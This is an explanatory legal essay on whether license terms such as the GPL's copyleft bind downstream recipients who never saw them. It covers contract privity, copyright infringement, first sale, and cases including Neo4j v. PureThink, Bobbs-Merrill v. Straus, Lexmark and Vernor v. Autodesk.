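# Whether license terms bind downstream recipients who never saw them: the GPL, the court cases and AI model licenses

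## Why a term binds one person and not another

A developer publishes a program under a license that requires anyone who passes it on to include the source code, the human-readable text of the program. A device maker builds the program into a home router. A shop buys some of these routers and sells one to a customer, and neither the shop nor the customer has seen the license. Does the maker, the shop or the customer owe the developer anything?

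A license is permission to do something the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a protected work. The GNU General Public License (GPL), one of the most widely used free software licenses, has a copyleft rule, which requires anyone who passes on the program or an adaptation of it to do so under the same license. Companies also attach licenses to open-weight AI models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download. Downstream parties are people who receive a program or model from someone other than the person who first set its terms. The work often reaches them through an intermediary, such as a chip supplier, a retailer or a website that hosts models.

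People who ask whether a license "binds" the person at the end of such a chain tend to treat three questions as one: whether that person made a promise, whether they need permission, and whether they received the copy free of any restriction. Contract law governs the first question, and copyright law governs the other two. The rules below are US rules unless another country is named.

### Promises and their parties

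A contract requires one side to make an offer and the other to assent to it, which means agreeing by words or conduct. American law also requires consideration, which means that each side gives something in exchange. For example, the shop pays forty dollars a router, and the device maker delivers them.

Privity is the rule that a contract binds only its parties. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), a grill operator at a restaurant chain had signed a job application that required private arbitration of any dispute with the employer. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law then sued the chain in court, seeking money on the worker's behalf. A federal statute strongly favors arbitration, but the majority held that the agreement did not bind the agency because the agency had never signed it: "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind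 a nonparty."

The shop is in the same position as the agency. Suppose the device maker signed a contract with the developer and promised that source code would accompany every router. If the shop sells routers without it, the developer can sue the device maker for breach but has no contract claim against the shop, which made no promise even if it knew about the device maker's. A careful developer would have asked for a flow-down clause, which obliges a recipient to impose the same terms on the next recipient. Even then, the shop would ordinarily owe its promise to the device maker, and if the device maker left the clause out of its contract with the shop, the shop would have made no promise about source code.

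Contract law lets some people outside a contract, called third-party beneficiaries, enforce it because it was made for their benefit. If a father pays a builder to mend his daughter's roof, the daughter may be able to sue the builder. In *Copyleft Hanging*, Arne and Martin (2016) apply the idea to a software company that licenses code from a developer under the GPL, sells a customer a product built on that code, and refuses to hand over the source. If the GPL is a contract, the customer may have a direct claim as its beneficiary. If it is only a permission, only the developer can sue, and the developer may not care. No court had decided the point when they wrote. A Texas dispute between the software firm Versata and its customer Ameriprise had raised it but settled before the court decided it.

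### Rights against strangers

Copyright binds people who never agreed to it. In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, the federal appeals judge Easterbrook (1996) called it "a right against the world", whereas contract leaves strangers to "do as they please". The product in that case was a set of discs holding listings from more than 3,000 telephone directories and a program for searching them. Easterbrook wrote that the license in the box would not affect someone who found the discs on the street, but copyright would still limit the finder's ability to copy the search program. The court assumed that the listings had no copyright, so under its reasoning neither copyright nor the license would have stopped the finder from copying them.

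*17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* lists the only acts that need the copyright owner's permission. The most important for software are reproducing the work, preparing adaptations of it, and distributing copies to the public by sale, rental or lending. Reading a book is not on the list, and neither is running a program. A computer generally has to copy a program to run it, but a separate section of the Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy make that further copy. In the router chain, the device maker plainly needs permission because it copies the program into every unit. The buyer who plugs the router in ordinarily needs none. The shop distributes copies, so it needs either permission or an exception.

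Never having seen the terms is no defense for the shop, because direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent. Courts applied this rule long before software existed. In *Chappell Co. v. Costa*, printers hired to print the words of a popular song argued that they had not known anyone owned it. Judge Bondy (1942) held that this would be no defense even if they proved it. One of the earlier cases he cited is very close to the modern problem of an intermediary dropping license terms. A publisher had a license to print a story on condition that it also print the copyright notice, but it left the notice off by mistake. Someone unaware of the copyright copied the story from that publication, and an appeals court held the copier liable for damages.

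Bondy also cited an appeals court in New York that had called this result harsh and said it would hesitate a long while before awarding damages against someone who had no warning and used material that appeared to be free. But that court left the point undecided, and Bondy followed the older cases.

An infringer's ignorance can reduce the damages they owe. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, the part of the Copyright Act on infringement and its remedies, an owner may choose statutory damages, usually $750 to $30,000 per work, instead of proving a loss. A court may award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer proves that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that they were infringing.

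A defendant can easily lose even that discount. Whitney Harper had downloaded 37 songs through file-sharing software and said she thought this was like listening to internet radio. The trial court set damages at $200 a song, or $7,400. In *Maverick Recording Company v. Harper*, Judge Clement (2010) raised the figure to $750 a song, or $27,750, because the record companies had put proper copyright notices on the published discs. Under the statute, a plea of innocence carries no weight if the defendant had access to published recordings with such a notice, so Harper's understanding of the law did not matter.

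The strict rule applies to people who themselves copy, adapt or distribute, not to those who help someone else infringe. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held, in a case between the internet provider Cox and Sony Music, that contributory infringement requires intent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a plaintiff can show intent only if the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. An intermediary that sells copies therefore runs a risk of liability that one supplying only the internet connection mostly does not.

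### Copies that come free

The shop's best answer to the developer is the first sale rule, also called exhaustion, which lets the owner of a lawfully made copy resell it without the copyright holder's consent. The rule is in section 109 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code. The House committee that reported on the section explained that once a copyright owner sells a copy of a book outright, copyright no longer controls its resale price or any other condition on its later use or sale. A seller can still make the buyer promise something about resale and sue that buyer for breach of contract, but not for copyright infringement. The seller has no claim against a later purchaser, who made no promise.

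The freedom covers only passing the copy on, not making more copies. It belongs to owners, not to people who rented or borrowed a copy, which is why software companies so often insist that they license their copies and never sell them. The copy must also be lawfully made, so reselling a pirated record is infringement even if the reseller acquired it honestly.

Because the copies must be lawfully made, the shop's right to sell them depends on conduct it cannot see. If the device maker kept to the license, the shop owns lawful copies and may sell them without the developer's permission. If the device maker copied the program without permission, the shop infringes with every router it sells. The House committee also wanted the defendant to have to prove that the copies were lawfully made, because defendants know best how they got them. That is a fair assumption about someone who buys from a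 street stall, but less fair about a retailer at the end of an electronics supply chain, who may not know what code the devices contain. It is also arguable whether copies count as lawfully made when the device maker had permission to make them and broke only a term about how to distribute them.

### Conditions, covenants and preemption

A license can contain both conditions and covenants. A condition is a term on which the permission depends, so acting without meeting it can infringe copyright. For example, if a license says "You may distribute this program provided that you keep this notice on it," someone who removes the notice no longer has permission to distribute the program. A covenant is a promise whose breach gives rise to a contract claim but leaves the permission in place, as when a licensee promises to send the developer a sales report every January and forgets. Adams Drafting's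 *Another Reason Why It’s Important to Distinguish Between Conditions and Obligations* quotes a federal appeals court that gave roughly these definitions in a dispute over a cheating program for the game World of Warcraft. There is some dispute about how courts tell the two apart.

A covenant in a license binds only people who promised to keep it. A condition also limits downstream recipients who made no promise, because anyone who copies without meeting it is copying without permission.

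Under section 301 of the US Copyright Act, federal law preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that assert rights equivalent to those of copyright, and these can include contract claims. If a developer sued in contract only because the defendant had copied the program, a court might well dismiss the claim as copyright under another name. A claim that the defendant broke a promise to publish source code includes something that copyright lacks. In the Texas case, as Arne and Martin recount, the federal court looked for such an "extra element" and found it in the duty to disclose source code. Easterbrook reasoned similarly that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright because it doesn't bind anyone else, but he declined to hold that everything labeled a contract escapes preemption. His reasoning suggests that this defense against preemption weakens the more a supposed contract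 claims to govern everyone who touches a work.

### Three routes to a stranger

A term can still reach someone who never dealt with the person who wrote it. There are three ways for this to happen.

Matthew Zeidenberg bought ProCD's telephone discs in 1994 from a store in Madison, Wisconsin, not from ProCD. The consumer edition's license allowed only non-commercial use, but Zeidenberg formed a company and sold the listings over the internet. The trial court held the license ineffective because its terms were inside the box and a buyer cannot agree to hidden terms. The appeals court reversed in an opinion by Judge Easterbrook. It held that a seller may invite acceptance by conduct, and that ProCD had invited customers to accept by using the software after a chance to read the license. The box mentioned the license, the program displayed it and would not run until the user accepted, and a customer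 who disliked the terms could return the package for a refund.

Each of those facts helped make the conduct look like agreement. None of them applies to the router buyer, who plugs in the device without seeing a license at any stage and so has not obviously agreed to anything.

**A permission that comes only with the term.** This route does not depend on anyone's agreement. The developer offers a permission on stated conditions, and anyone who wants to copy, adapt or distribute the work can meet the conditions, find some other legal ground, or refrain. As Arne and Martin describe it, the software company is free to ignore the license, but if it goes ahead without complying, it is an infringer. The same is true of a person who has never read the license, because they have no other permission. In Easterbrook's phrase, "silence means a ban on copying." The route appeals to developers because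 it works in many countries. Contract rules differ from country to country, but some 172 countries had joined the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, when Arne and Martin wrote, and its members protect one another's authors. However, the route cannot reach acts that copyright does not restrict or works that it does not protect, and whether copyright protects the weights of an AI model is unsettled.

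Some duties come from a statute. Section 109 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone in possession of a copy of a computer program to rent it out for commercial advantage without the copyright owner's permission. The ban applies even to someone who owns the copy outright, and even if no license mentions rental. A shop that rented out programs on disc without permission would infringe copyright but commit no crime. It could probably rent out a router, because the ban exempts a program built into a machine if the program cannot be copied during the machine's ordinary operation. U.S. law also imposes a fine of up to $2,500 on anyone who removes a copyright notice with fraudulent intent.

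Statutory duties like these are narrow, and none requires anyone to publish source code. The federal court in the Texas case wrote that "Copyright law imposes no open source obligations." In the router chain, a duty to publish source code has to come from a promise or from the conditions of a permission.

### Stopping, paying and performing

A copyright owner can win against a downstream party and still not get what the license called for. Suppose the device maker has infringed and refuses to release its source code. The remedies in the U.S. Copyright Office's text of the Act are injunctions, the seizure and destruction of infringing copies, damages or the infringer's profits, and sometimes legal costs. They do not include an order to carry out the license. Only the owner of the right may bring the claim, and only within three years.

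An injunction comes closest to getting customers the source code, but its purpose is "to prevent or restrain infringement", and a device maker can stop infringing by taking its routers off the market. According to *What legal remedies exist for breach of GPL software?*, an injunction in a GPL case usually means that the infringer must stop distributing the noncompliant software. Arne and Martin therefore warn that a successful infringement suit will not necessarily get the customer the source code. A company with a warehouse full of routers has a good reason to publish the code so that it can sell them again, but it can choose not to.

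Specific performance is a contract remedy in which a court orders someone to do what they promised. American courts treat it as exceptional and generally prefer to award money. Still, the law firm Davis+Gilbert points out that a contract claim over the GPL could include a demand for disclosure of source code. In one such case, Artifex v. Hancom, the court declined to dismiss a request for specific performance at the opening stage, the National Law Review reports, but that ruling did not grant the request. The shop in the router chain made no promise, so a court has nothing to make it perform. At worst, a court could order it to stop selling and to pay money.

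Courts elsewhere may be more willing to order performance. Engelfriet (2007), a Dutch patent attorney, described specific performance as a routine remedy in European civil law, in which a court orders someone who broke a promise to do what they promised, with daily fines if necessary. In the same message, *Major Blow to Copyleft Theory*, sent to a mailing list on open-source licensing, Engelfriet said he had never understood why common-law countries treat this remedy as special.

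## How the GPL reaches each new recipient

The GPL relies mainly on permission. Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF) to promote software that users can study, change and share, wrote the first version in 1989. Version 2 followed in 1991 and version 3 in 2007. Developers still use both. The Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system in many home routers, is under version 2. The GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* describes version 3 as an evolution of version 2, with much of the new text only clarifying the old.

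Anyone may run a GPL program, copy it, change it and charge for copies. The main duties begin when someone distributes it, so a company that changes the program and uses it only in its own offices has none of them. Under version 2, which SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* reproduces, a distributor must keep the copyright and license notices intact and give each recipient a copy of the license. A distributor who has modified the program must license the whole modified work under the GPL. A distributor who ships the compiled form, which a machine can run but people can hardly read, must include the source code or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to anyone who asks.

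### Three clauses for people who never signed

Under section 5 of GPL version 2, recipients do not have to accept the license, since they have not signed it, but "nothing else grants you permission to modify or distribute the Program." Anyone who modifies or distributes the program indicates acceptance by doing so. In Artifex v. Hancom, a California court was willing to assume that this conduct also forms a contract. An infringement claim does not depend on that, because a company that denies having accepted the GPL usually has no permission to modify or distribute the program.

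Under section 6 of the GPL, each time someone redistributes the program, the recipient automatically receives a license from the original licensor on the same terms. The person who passes on the copy does not grant this license and is not responsible for making the recipient comply with it.

Section 4, reprinted in a Netgear product manual on ManualsOnline, voids any attempt to copy, modify, sublicense or distribute the program outside the license and automatically ends the violator's rights. People who received copies or rights from the violator keep their licenses as long as they themselves comply fully.

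Version 3 keeps this design in sections 8, 9 and 10, with some fixes. The GNU Project's *The GNU General Public License v3.0* replaces "distribute" with "convey", which covers any copying or sharing that enables other people to make or receive copies. The drafters chose a new word partly because the meaning of "distribute" varies between countries. Section 9 makes explicit that nobody has to accept the license to receive or run a copy. Section 10 repeats the automatic license from the original licensors and extends it to company sales. A firm that buys another's business and receives a copy of the program with it also gets the seller's licenses, and a right to the source code if the seller has it or can reasonably get it.

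The largest change concerns termination. Under version 2, as the GNU Project explains, a violator lost all rights permanently and had to ask the copyright holders, who could number in the thousands for a single product, to restore them. Under section 8 of version 3, rights return provisionally once the violator stops all violations. They return permanently if the copyright holder gives no notice of the violation within the next 60 days, or if a first-time violator fixes the problem within 30 days of receiving a notice.

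Under version 2, a violator could argue that downloading a fresh copy brought a new license, because section 6 grants one with every redistribution. Under section 8 of version 3, someone whose rights have ended and have not been permanently reinstated cannot get a new license to the same material this way.

### Why there is no sublicense

In many commercial distribution chains, the owner of a program licenses a distributor, and the distributor grants sublicenses to its customers. The distributor cannot grant more rights than it has. If the owner cancels the distributor's license, the customers may lose theirs too, depending on the contracts and the country.

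The GPL avoids this by having the developer license each recipient directly, even when a device maker supplies the copy. Section 2 of version 3 forbids sublicensing and states that section 10 makes it unnecessary. A customer therefore does not have to investigate whether everyone further up the chain complied. But the device maker also has no power to relax the developer's terms. If a customer such as a shop is told by the device maker that it need not bother with the source code, the shop cannot use that assurance in court against the developer.

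The wording of version 2 leaves a small doubt about recipients whose copies came without the license. Section 4 protects people who received copies from the violator "under this License", and a company that deleted the license from its product did not obviously distribute anything under it. Section 6 is broader, since it applies each time anyone redistributes the program. The better reading is probably that recipients have a license either way, since otherwise they would lose their rights because the violator hid the license from them. A worried recipient can also download the developer's own release, which clearly comes with a license.

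### One router from developer to buyer

Suppose a developer releases a program under version 2 of the GPL. A device maker modifies it, copies it onto 10,000 routers, deletes the license text and the developer's copyright notice, and supplies neither the source code nor an offer of it. A shop buys 200 of the routers and sells one to a customer.

A developer needs nobody's permission to publish code they wrote alone. If other people contributed, each ordinarily owns the copyright in their own contribution, and the developer needs a license from them, which the GPL normally provides. Each contributor can sue only over their own part.

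The device maker needed permission to adapt, copy and distribute the program. The GPL offered that permission at no charge, but the device maker did not keep to its terms. The first-sale doctrine does not excuse the copying, so the developer can stop the sales and claim money, but cannot force the device maker to publish the source.

Deleting the notices may be a separate wrong. Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act forbids removing copyright information from a work, including its terms of use, by anyone who knows or has reason to know that this will enable or hide infringement. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, limited such claims in a case about the coding assistant Copilot. According to the title of *Nothing to Remove*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Fenwick, the court held that Copilot creates new code rather than copies stripped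 of their notices. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on behalf of a digital rights group as a refusal to stretch a narrow provision. The device maker's conduct is much closer to what the provision ordinarily covers, because the company took an existing program and deleted the notice from it.

The shop's position is the hardest to work out. The first-sale doctrine protects the shop only if the device maker made the copies lawfully, and it is debatable under the GPL when the copies stopped being lawful.

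The developer would point out that version 2 grants permission to "copy and distribute" the compiled program only if the source, or an offer of it, comes with the program. On that view, the device maker never had permission to copy the code onto routers it meant to ship without source, and all 10,000 copies are unlawful. The shop would reply that the device maker broke the terms only when the first router left the factory, so the copies it had already made were lawful. Even if the shop is right, section 4 ended the device maker's rights with that first shipment. Every copy made afterwards was unlawful, which leaves a shop that bought from a later production run with few arguments.

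Version 3 gives the shop a somewhat stronger argument. Section 2 lets people make copies "without conditions" if they do not convey them and their license remains in force. The shop could argue that this covered the copies on routers still in the factory. The developer would answer that the device maker made those copies to sell and then sold them.

If first sale does not protect the shop, it can still rely on the GPL, because the device maker's breach did not cancel the shop's license from the developer. But to comply with that license, the shop would have to supply the license text and the source code for this router, which it can get only from the device maker. Version 2 lets people pass on a written offer of source code they received from someone else, but only if they distribute noncommercially, and the shop is selling the router.

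The developer can therefore demand that the shop stop selling the other 199 routers, and can claim money for the one it sold. German courts have enforced the GPL against resellers who trusted their suppliers. In the United States, the missing notice would let the shop, unlike Whitney Harper, plead innocent infringement, and a court might then reduce damages to the $200 minimum.

The buyer who only uses the router owes the developer nothing, but a buyer who copies the software out of it and posts it online needs a license. The developer grants the buyer one on the GPL's terms, which covers the developer's code but not the manufacturer's changes. Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio concerns whether the buyer can also demand the source code from the manufacturer.

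### Does the GPL spread by itself?

The developer's license automatically comes with every copy of the developer's code, no matter who passes it on. In this one respect, it is fair to call the GPL viral, as critics have long done on the theory that a company's own code becomes GPL code when the company mixes GPL code into its product.

The device maker's own code is licensed only when the device maker grants a license. Suppose it wrote 5,000 lines to control the router's radio and built them into the modified program. Section 2 of version 2, in the copy published as SiSU's *GNU General Public License v2*, requires a distributor to cause the whole modified work "to be licensed as a whole at no charge to all third parties". The device maker must therefore license the radio code. Until it does, that code has no license, because the device maker owns the copyright and the developer cannot grant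 rights in code it doesn't own.

A device maker that ignores the instruction has infringed the developer's copyright. To avoid further infringement, it can publish the radio code under the GPL, replace the developer's program, buy a separate license if the developer will sell one, or take the product off the market. It may still owe money for the routers it has already shipped. A customer who obtained the radio code and published it, believing the GPL already applied to it, would be infringing the device maker's copyright.

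The outcome is different if the device maker put a GPL notice on the complete program, because then the maker itself has offered the license. A court might also order the maker to release its code if someone brings a contract claim.

Section 2 does not extend the duty to parts of a product that do not derive from the GPL program and that people can reasonably consider separate works, as long as the company distributes them separately. Merely storing an unrelated program on the same disk or chip does not bring it under the license. But if the company distributes those same parts within a larger work based on the GPL program, it must license the whole work under the GPL. Lawyers disagree about where one program ends and another begins, particularly when two programs call each other while running. The answer depends as much on what copyright law counts as an adaptation as on the license.

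### Restrictions that someone adds on the way

Section 6 of GPL version 2 and section 10 of version 3 bar anyone who passes on the program from imposing "further restrictions" on the rights that recipients get. A device maker, for example, may not add a customer agreement that forbids copying the program. Version 3 lists some prohibited restrictions, including charging a royalty for using those rights.

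The ban does not bind the original author, who is the source of the permission and does not need the GPL to publish. *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (Kühn, 2026) describes a trick that had become common by the time version 3 was being drafted. A company would publish a program with the full text of version 2 in one file and a notice in another file saying that the license was version 2 except that nobody could use the program commercially. The ban applied only to licensees, so it did not help users. In Kühn's account, users of version 2 software had to assume that the strictest reading applied.

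The drafters of version 3 responded with a paragraph in section 7. If the program arrives with a notice that it is under "this License along with a term that is a further restriction," the recipient "may remove that term." *The Logo Trap* (Westerik, 2026) explains that section 7 also has a closed list of six kinds of extra requirement that a copyright holder may add and a recipient may not remove, such as preserving reasonable author credits or withholding trademark rights. Any other added requirement counts as a further restriction.

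This power is unusual for a downstream recipient. Ordinarily, a person who dislikes a term in a copyright license can refuse the license but cannot remove the term and keep the rest.

### Neo4j v. PureThink

The only American case to test the power was decided against the people who used it. Neo4j makes a database that stores information as a network of connected points. It used to offer the Enterprise Edition under a paid license or, for free, under the Affero GPL (AGPL). The AGPL is nearly identical to version 3 of the GPL, but its section 13 also requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer the service's users the source code. According to the Northern District of California (2021), Neo4j released version 3.4 in May 2018 under the AGPL's terms together with the Commons Clause, which barred non-paying users from reselling the software and from selling certain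 support services. That November it released version 3.5 under a commercial license only.

John Mark Suhy founded PureThink, a consulting firm that was once a Neo4j partner. He later helped found an organization that took Neo4j version 3.4, replaced its license with the plain AGPL, and promoted the result, called ONgDB, as "free and open source" (Tushnet, 2021, *TM infringement and false advertising claims related to putative open source software*). Suhy knew the terms, but the legal question would have been the same for someone who had never seen them, because the right to remove a restriction comes from the license text and not from dealings with Neo4j.

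Neo4j sued in 2018. The court considered the dispute over the Commons Clause as part of claims about trademarks and false advertising. If Suhy had no right to remove the clause, ONgDB was not a free and open-source version of Neo4j's product, and advertising it as one was false.

The trial court ruled for Neo4j in May 2021, and the Open Source Initiative's *User beware* quotes its reasoning. Because the AGPL defines "you" as the licensee, the court read sections 7 and 10 as stopping licensees, but not the licensor, from adding restrictions. The court also thought that reading the license to limit an owner's right to choose its own terms would be contrary to contract and copyright law.

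Suhy and the companies appealed the preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is still going on, and lost in February 2022. The Ninth Circuit panel held that section 7 lets a downstream licensee remove only restrictions that "an upstream licensee" had added. Mitchell (2022), a lawyer who writes about software licensing, pointed out that the decision is marked on its first page as not precedent. The panel amended the decision the next month (*Neo4j, Inc. v. Purethink, LLC*, 2022).

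Back in the trial court, Kühn served as an expert witness for the defense, but Kühn's report did not persuade the judge, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy (2023), the charity where Kühn works. After a trial, the court awarded Neo4j damages, and Suhy appealed again in 2024. The Conservancy and the FSF both filed briefs, but the appeals court never ruled. Kühn wrote in April 2026 that the case had ended in a voluntary dismissal. Such a dismissal ordinarily leaves the trial court's judgment in place between the parties, but other courts do not have to follow that judgment.

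The trial court's point about the word "you" is sound for section 10, because a ban on what licensees may impose does not restrict the licensor. But it settles much less about section 7, where "you" is also the licensee but the licensee's right depends on what notice came with the program, not on who wrote it. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) argues that the court inferred a right for licensors from the silence of section 10 and let it override a right that section 7 grants expressly. The drafting history supports this argument. In a note that Westerik quotes, the drafters said they were particularly concerned about program authors who put their own work under the GPL and add a term that contradicts it, such as a ban on commercial use.

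Neo4j's best argument is that it wrote and owned the software. Nobody disputes that it could have refused to license version 3.4 at all, and the Commons Clause made its wishes obvious. A court may well prefer a company's deliberate addition to a paragraph deep inside a standard form. But Neo4j could have written its own license without the removal paragraph, and it chose instead to append the Commons Clause to the complete AGPL, which includes that paragraph. The reading that favors Suhy therefore seems better. Still, a recipient who deletes such a clause today runs the risk that an American court might disagree, since the only rulings on the point went against that reading.

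### The OnlyOffice logo

Another dispute began in March 2026, over added terms that look more like the kind the AGPL permits. The Latvian company Ascensio licenses its office suite, OnlyOffice, under the AGPL with two additions. Distributors must keep the original product logo, and nobody receives any right to use OnlyOffice's trademarks. A group of European companies including Nextcloud released a modified version called Euro-Office without the logo. OnlyOffice then suspended its partnership with Nextcloud and accused the project of breaching the license.

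OnlyOffice argues, in Westerik's summary, that the permission to modify the program comes only with the two additions attached, so anyone who drops them has no permission. That follows the GPL's own logic, and each addition resembles an item on the closed list in section 7. Together, though, they require people to display a logo they have no right to display. Westerik concludes that the combination is a further restriction, which recipients may remove, and Kühn adds that a logo was never a "reasonable legal notice". The FSF took a similar view in April. Its post, quoted in Slashdot's *FSF to OnlyOffice*, called the attempt to impose these terms "inconsistent with the freedoms granted by the license."

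None of them is a court, and the FSF does not own OnlyOffice's copyright. For a downstream recipient, the date of the copy may matter as much as the meaning of section 7. OnlyOffice added the two terms in 2021, at line 655 of its license file, and left the project's AGPL label unchanged. People who received the program before then got it without those terms, and Westerik considers it contested whether OnlyOffice could bind them to the additions afterwards.

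## Second-hand copies: Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus and Vernor v. Autodesk

The GPL matters most to people who copy or adapt a program. Someone who only wants to resell a copy may not need a license, because the first sale rule lets the owner of a lawfully made copy pass it on. Companies have tried for more than a century to control such resales, first with printed notices and later with license agreements.

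### A price printed in a novel

In May 1904 the publisher Bobbs-Merrill obtained the copyright in the novel *The Castaway*. It printed a retail price of one dollar under the copyright notice in every copy, and warned that "No dealer is licensed to sell it at a less price" and that it would treat a cheaper sale as infringement. The department store Macy's sold the book for 89 cents. It had bought about nine in ten of its copies wholesale, at roughly 40 percent off, and the rest at retail for the full dollar.

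Macy's admitted knowing about the notice when it bought the books, as had every wholesaler in the chain. But the wholesalers had not promised to enforce the price or to supply only shops that would respect it, and Macy's had promised nothing. The publisher's lawyers gave up any contract claim and relied on the copyright statute, which gave authors the sole right to "vend" their books. They argued that the holder of the whole right to sell can part with some of it and keep the rest.

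The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Bobbs-Merrill Co. v. Straus* (1908). It held that the publisher had exercised its right to vend when it sold the books at a price it accepted. The statute did not let the publisher use a notice to set the resale prices charged by future purchasers "with whom there is no privity of contract." A buyer could resell the book but not publish a new edition. Congress wrote this resale rule into the Copyright Act the following year.

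Whether someone has seen a term is a poor guide to whether it binds them. The printers in *Chappell v. Costa* would have lost even if they had proved that they knew nothing. Macy's knew the terms but won because it owned the books and had made no promise. The word "licensed" in the notice did not help the publisher, but the Court remarked that nobody in the case had claimed a "license agreement controlling the subsequent sales of the book." It did not decide what would happen if a publisher had one.

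### The same rule for patents

In 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to say whether patents worked the same way. It considered a similar restriction on patented goods in *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017). Lexmark sold toner cartridges at full price, or at about 20 percent off to customers who signed a contract to use the cartridge once and give the empty one to nobody but Lexmark. Other companies bought the empties anyway, got around a microchip that blocked reuse, and refilled and resold the cartridges. These companies had signed no contract with Lexmark, so Lexmark sued them for patent infringement.

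All eight justices who took part rejected Lexmark's claim over cartridges sold in the United States. Each sale had ended Lexmark's patent rights in that cartridge, even if the restriction was "clear and enforceable under contract law" against the customer who had signed. The lower court had treated exhaustion as a presumption about how much authority a seller gives a buyer, which the seller could rebut with a clear restriction. The Supreme Court held that exhaustion limits the patent right itself, so even a clear restriction cannot preserve that right after a sale.

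The Court traced both this rule and copyright's first sale rule to the common law's refusal to let sellers restrict what buyers later do with goods. It explained that goods on the market should not carry a "legal cloud on title," in a sentence that Rantanen highlights on a patent law blog. Seven justices also applied the rule to cartridges that Lexmark had sold abroad, following a 2013 decision that the first sale rule covers copies lawfully made and sold in other countries. An importer of goods that the rights holder sold overseas therefore has the same protection as a domestic reseller.

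But Lexmark's customers owned their cartridges. The Court distinguished a sale from a patent license, in which the patent owner allows someone to make or sell the invention and "is exchanging rights, not goods." A software company supplies a disc together with permission to use the software, and can argue that it sold neither.

### From an office sale to eBay

Autodesk makes AutoCAD, a design program. Under its license for Release 14, an older version on CD-ROM, Autodesk kept ownership of every copy. Customers could not transfer the software without Autodesk's consent, use it outside the Western Hemisphere or modify it. In 1999 Autodesk settled a dispute with a customer, Cardwell/Thomas & Associates (CTA), which it had accused of unauthorized use, and licensed ten copies of Release 14 to CTA as part of the settlement. The license terms were in the settlement agreement, on each package and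 on the screen during installation, and CTA agreed to them.

CTA later upgraded to a newer version for $495 a copy, when a new license cost $3,750. In return it was supposed to destroy the old copies, but it sold them at an office sale with the activation codes handwritten on the box.

Timothy Vernor, who has sold more than 10,000 items on eBay, bought four of these copies in April 2007. He had already sold one copy of Release 14 that he found at a garage sale in 2005. He knew of Autodesk's license but believed it did not bind him. He had never agreed to it, opened a sealed software packet or installed the program.

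Each time Vernor listed a copy, Autodesk sent eBay a copyright complaint. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website avoids liability for its users' infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material after such a complaint. It can restore the material if the user swears that the complaint was mistaken and the copyright owner does not sue. eBay removed the listing, then restored it after Vernor objected and Autodesk did not respond. When Vernor listed the last of the CTA copies, eBay suspended his account for a month.

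Vernor then asked a federal court to declare that his sales were lawful. The trial judge did so, reasoning that Autodesk had sold the discs because it let customers keep them forever. The Ninth Circuit overturned that judgment in *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc.* (2010).

### Who owned the discs

The judges had two lines of their own precedents. The older one came from *United States v. Wise* (1977), a criminal case about a man who sold prints of Hollywood films. The studios had supplied prints under written agreements, and the court examined each one to see whether it was a sale. Warner Brothers had supplied the actress Vanessa Redgrave with a print of *Camelot* at cost. She could not sell it, copy it or show it publicly, but she never had to return it, and the court thought this strongly resembled a sale with restrictions on use. The later line consisted of three software cases, decided between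 1993 and 2006, in which customers with restrictive licenses did not count as owners of their copies. The trial judge thought the two lines could not be reconciled and followed the older one.

The Ninth Circuit combined them into a three-part test. A software user is a licensee, not an owner, if the copyright owner specifies that it is granting a license, significantly restricts the user's ability to transfer the software, and imposes notable restrictions on use. Autodesk's agreement met all three parts, so CTA was a licensee. Since first sale protects only owners, CTA had no right to resell the discs. Vernor did not become an owner by buying them from CTA, and he could not pass ownership to his own buyers.

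The main weakness of the decision is that each part of the test concerns what the copyright owner wrote. Redgrave's print had two of the three features, a ban on transfer and limits on use, and the court had still thought it looked like a sale. Under the new test, a studio that used the same terms and called them a license would probably keep ownership. Vernor argued that the economic reality was a sale, because customers paid once and kept the software indefinitely. The court replied that neither fact was decisive.

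Vernor also relied on *Bobbs-Merrill*. The court answered that the 1908 case involved no license agreement and could not have addressed whether the right to use software is separate from ownership of a disc. This distinction has some merit, because the wholesalers who supplied Macy's had agreed to no restrictions, whereas CTA had accepted Autodesk's terms. But it depends on what the first holder agreed to, not on anything Vernor did, and it is odd that a company can avoid a limit on its rights by adding more restrictions to its standard form.

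The court called the policy arguments on both sides serious, but said that its precedents controlled the result and left any change to Congress. Autodesk said that control over resale lets it charge students less than businesses and helps it pursue pirates. The software industry's trade association argued that customers pay for the code, not for a cheap disc. On the other side, eBay pointed out that second-hand markets sell works for less and keep them available after the publisher stops selling them. The American Library Association feared that book publishers and film studios would copy the software industry's licenses.

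They sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether Autodesk had misused its copyright, a defense that can suspend the owner's right to enforce it. Princeton CITP's *The Digital Death of Copyright's First Sale Doctrine* records that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2011, so *Vernor* remains the rule in the western states. Courts elsewhere may differ. In 2005, for example, the federal appeals court in New York held that an employer owned its copies of programs it had paid a developer to write, where the two had no written license and the employer could use the programs forever.

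### No promise, and no title

The court in *Vernor* enforced no promise against Vernor, although people sometimes describe the case as one in which a license bound a buyer who had never agreed to it. The court did not find that he had accepted Autodesk's terms by knowing about them or by buying a box with the terms on it. If he had taken his discs to Paris, Autodesk would have had no contract claim against him under the clause about the Western Hemisphere.

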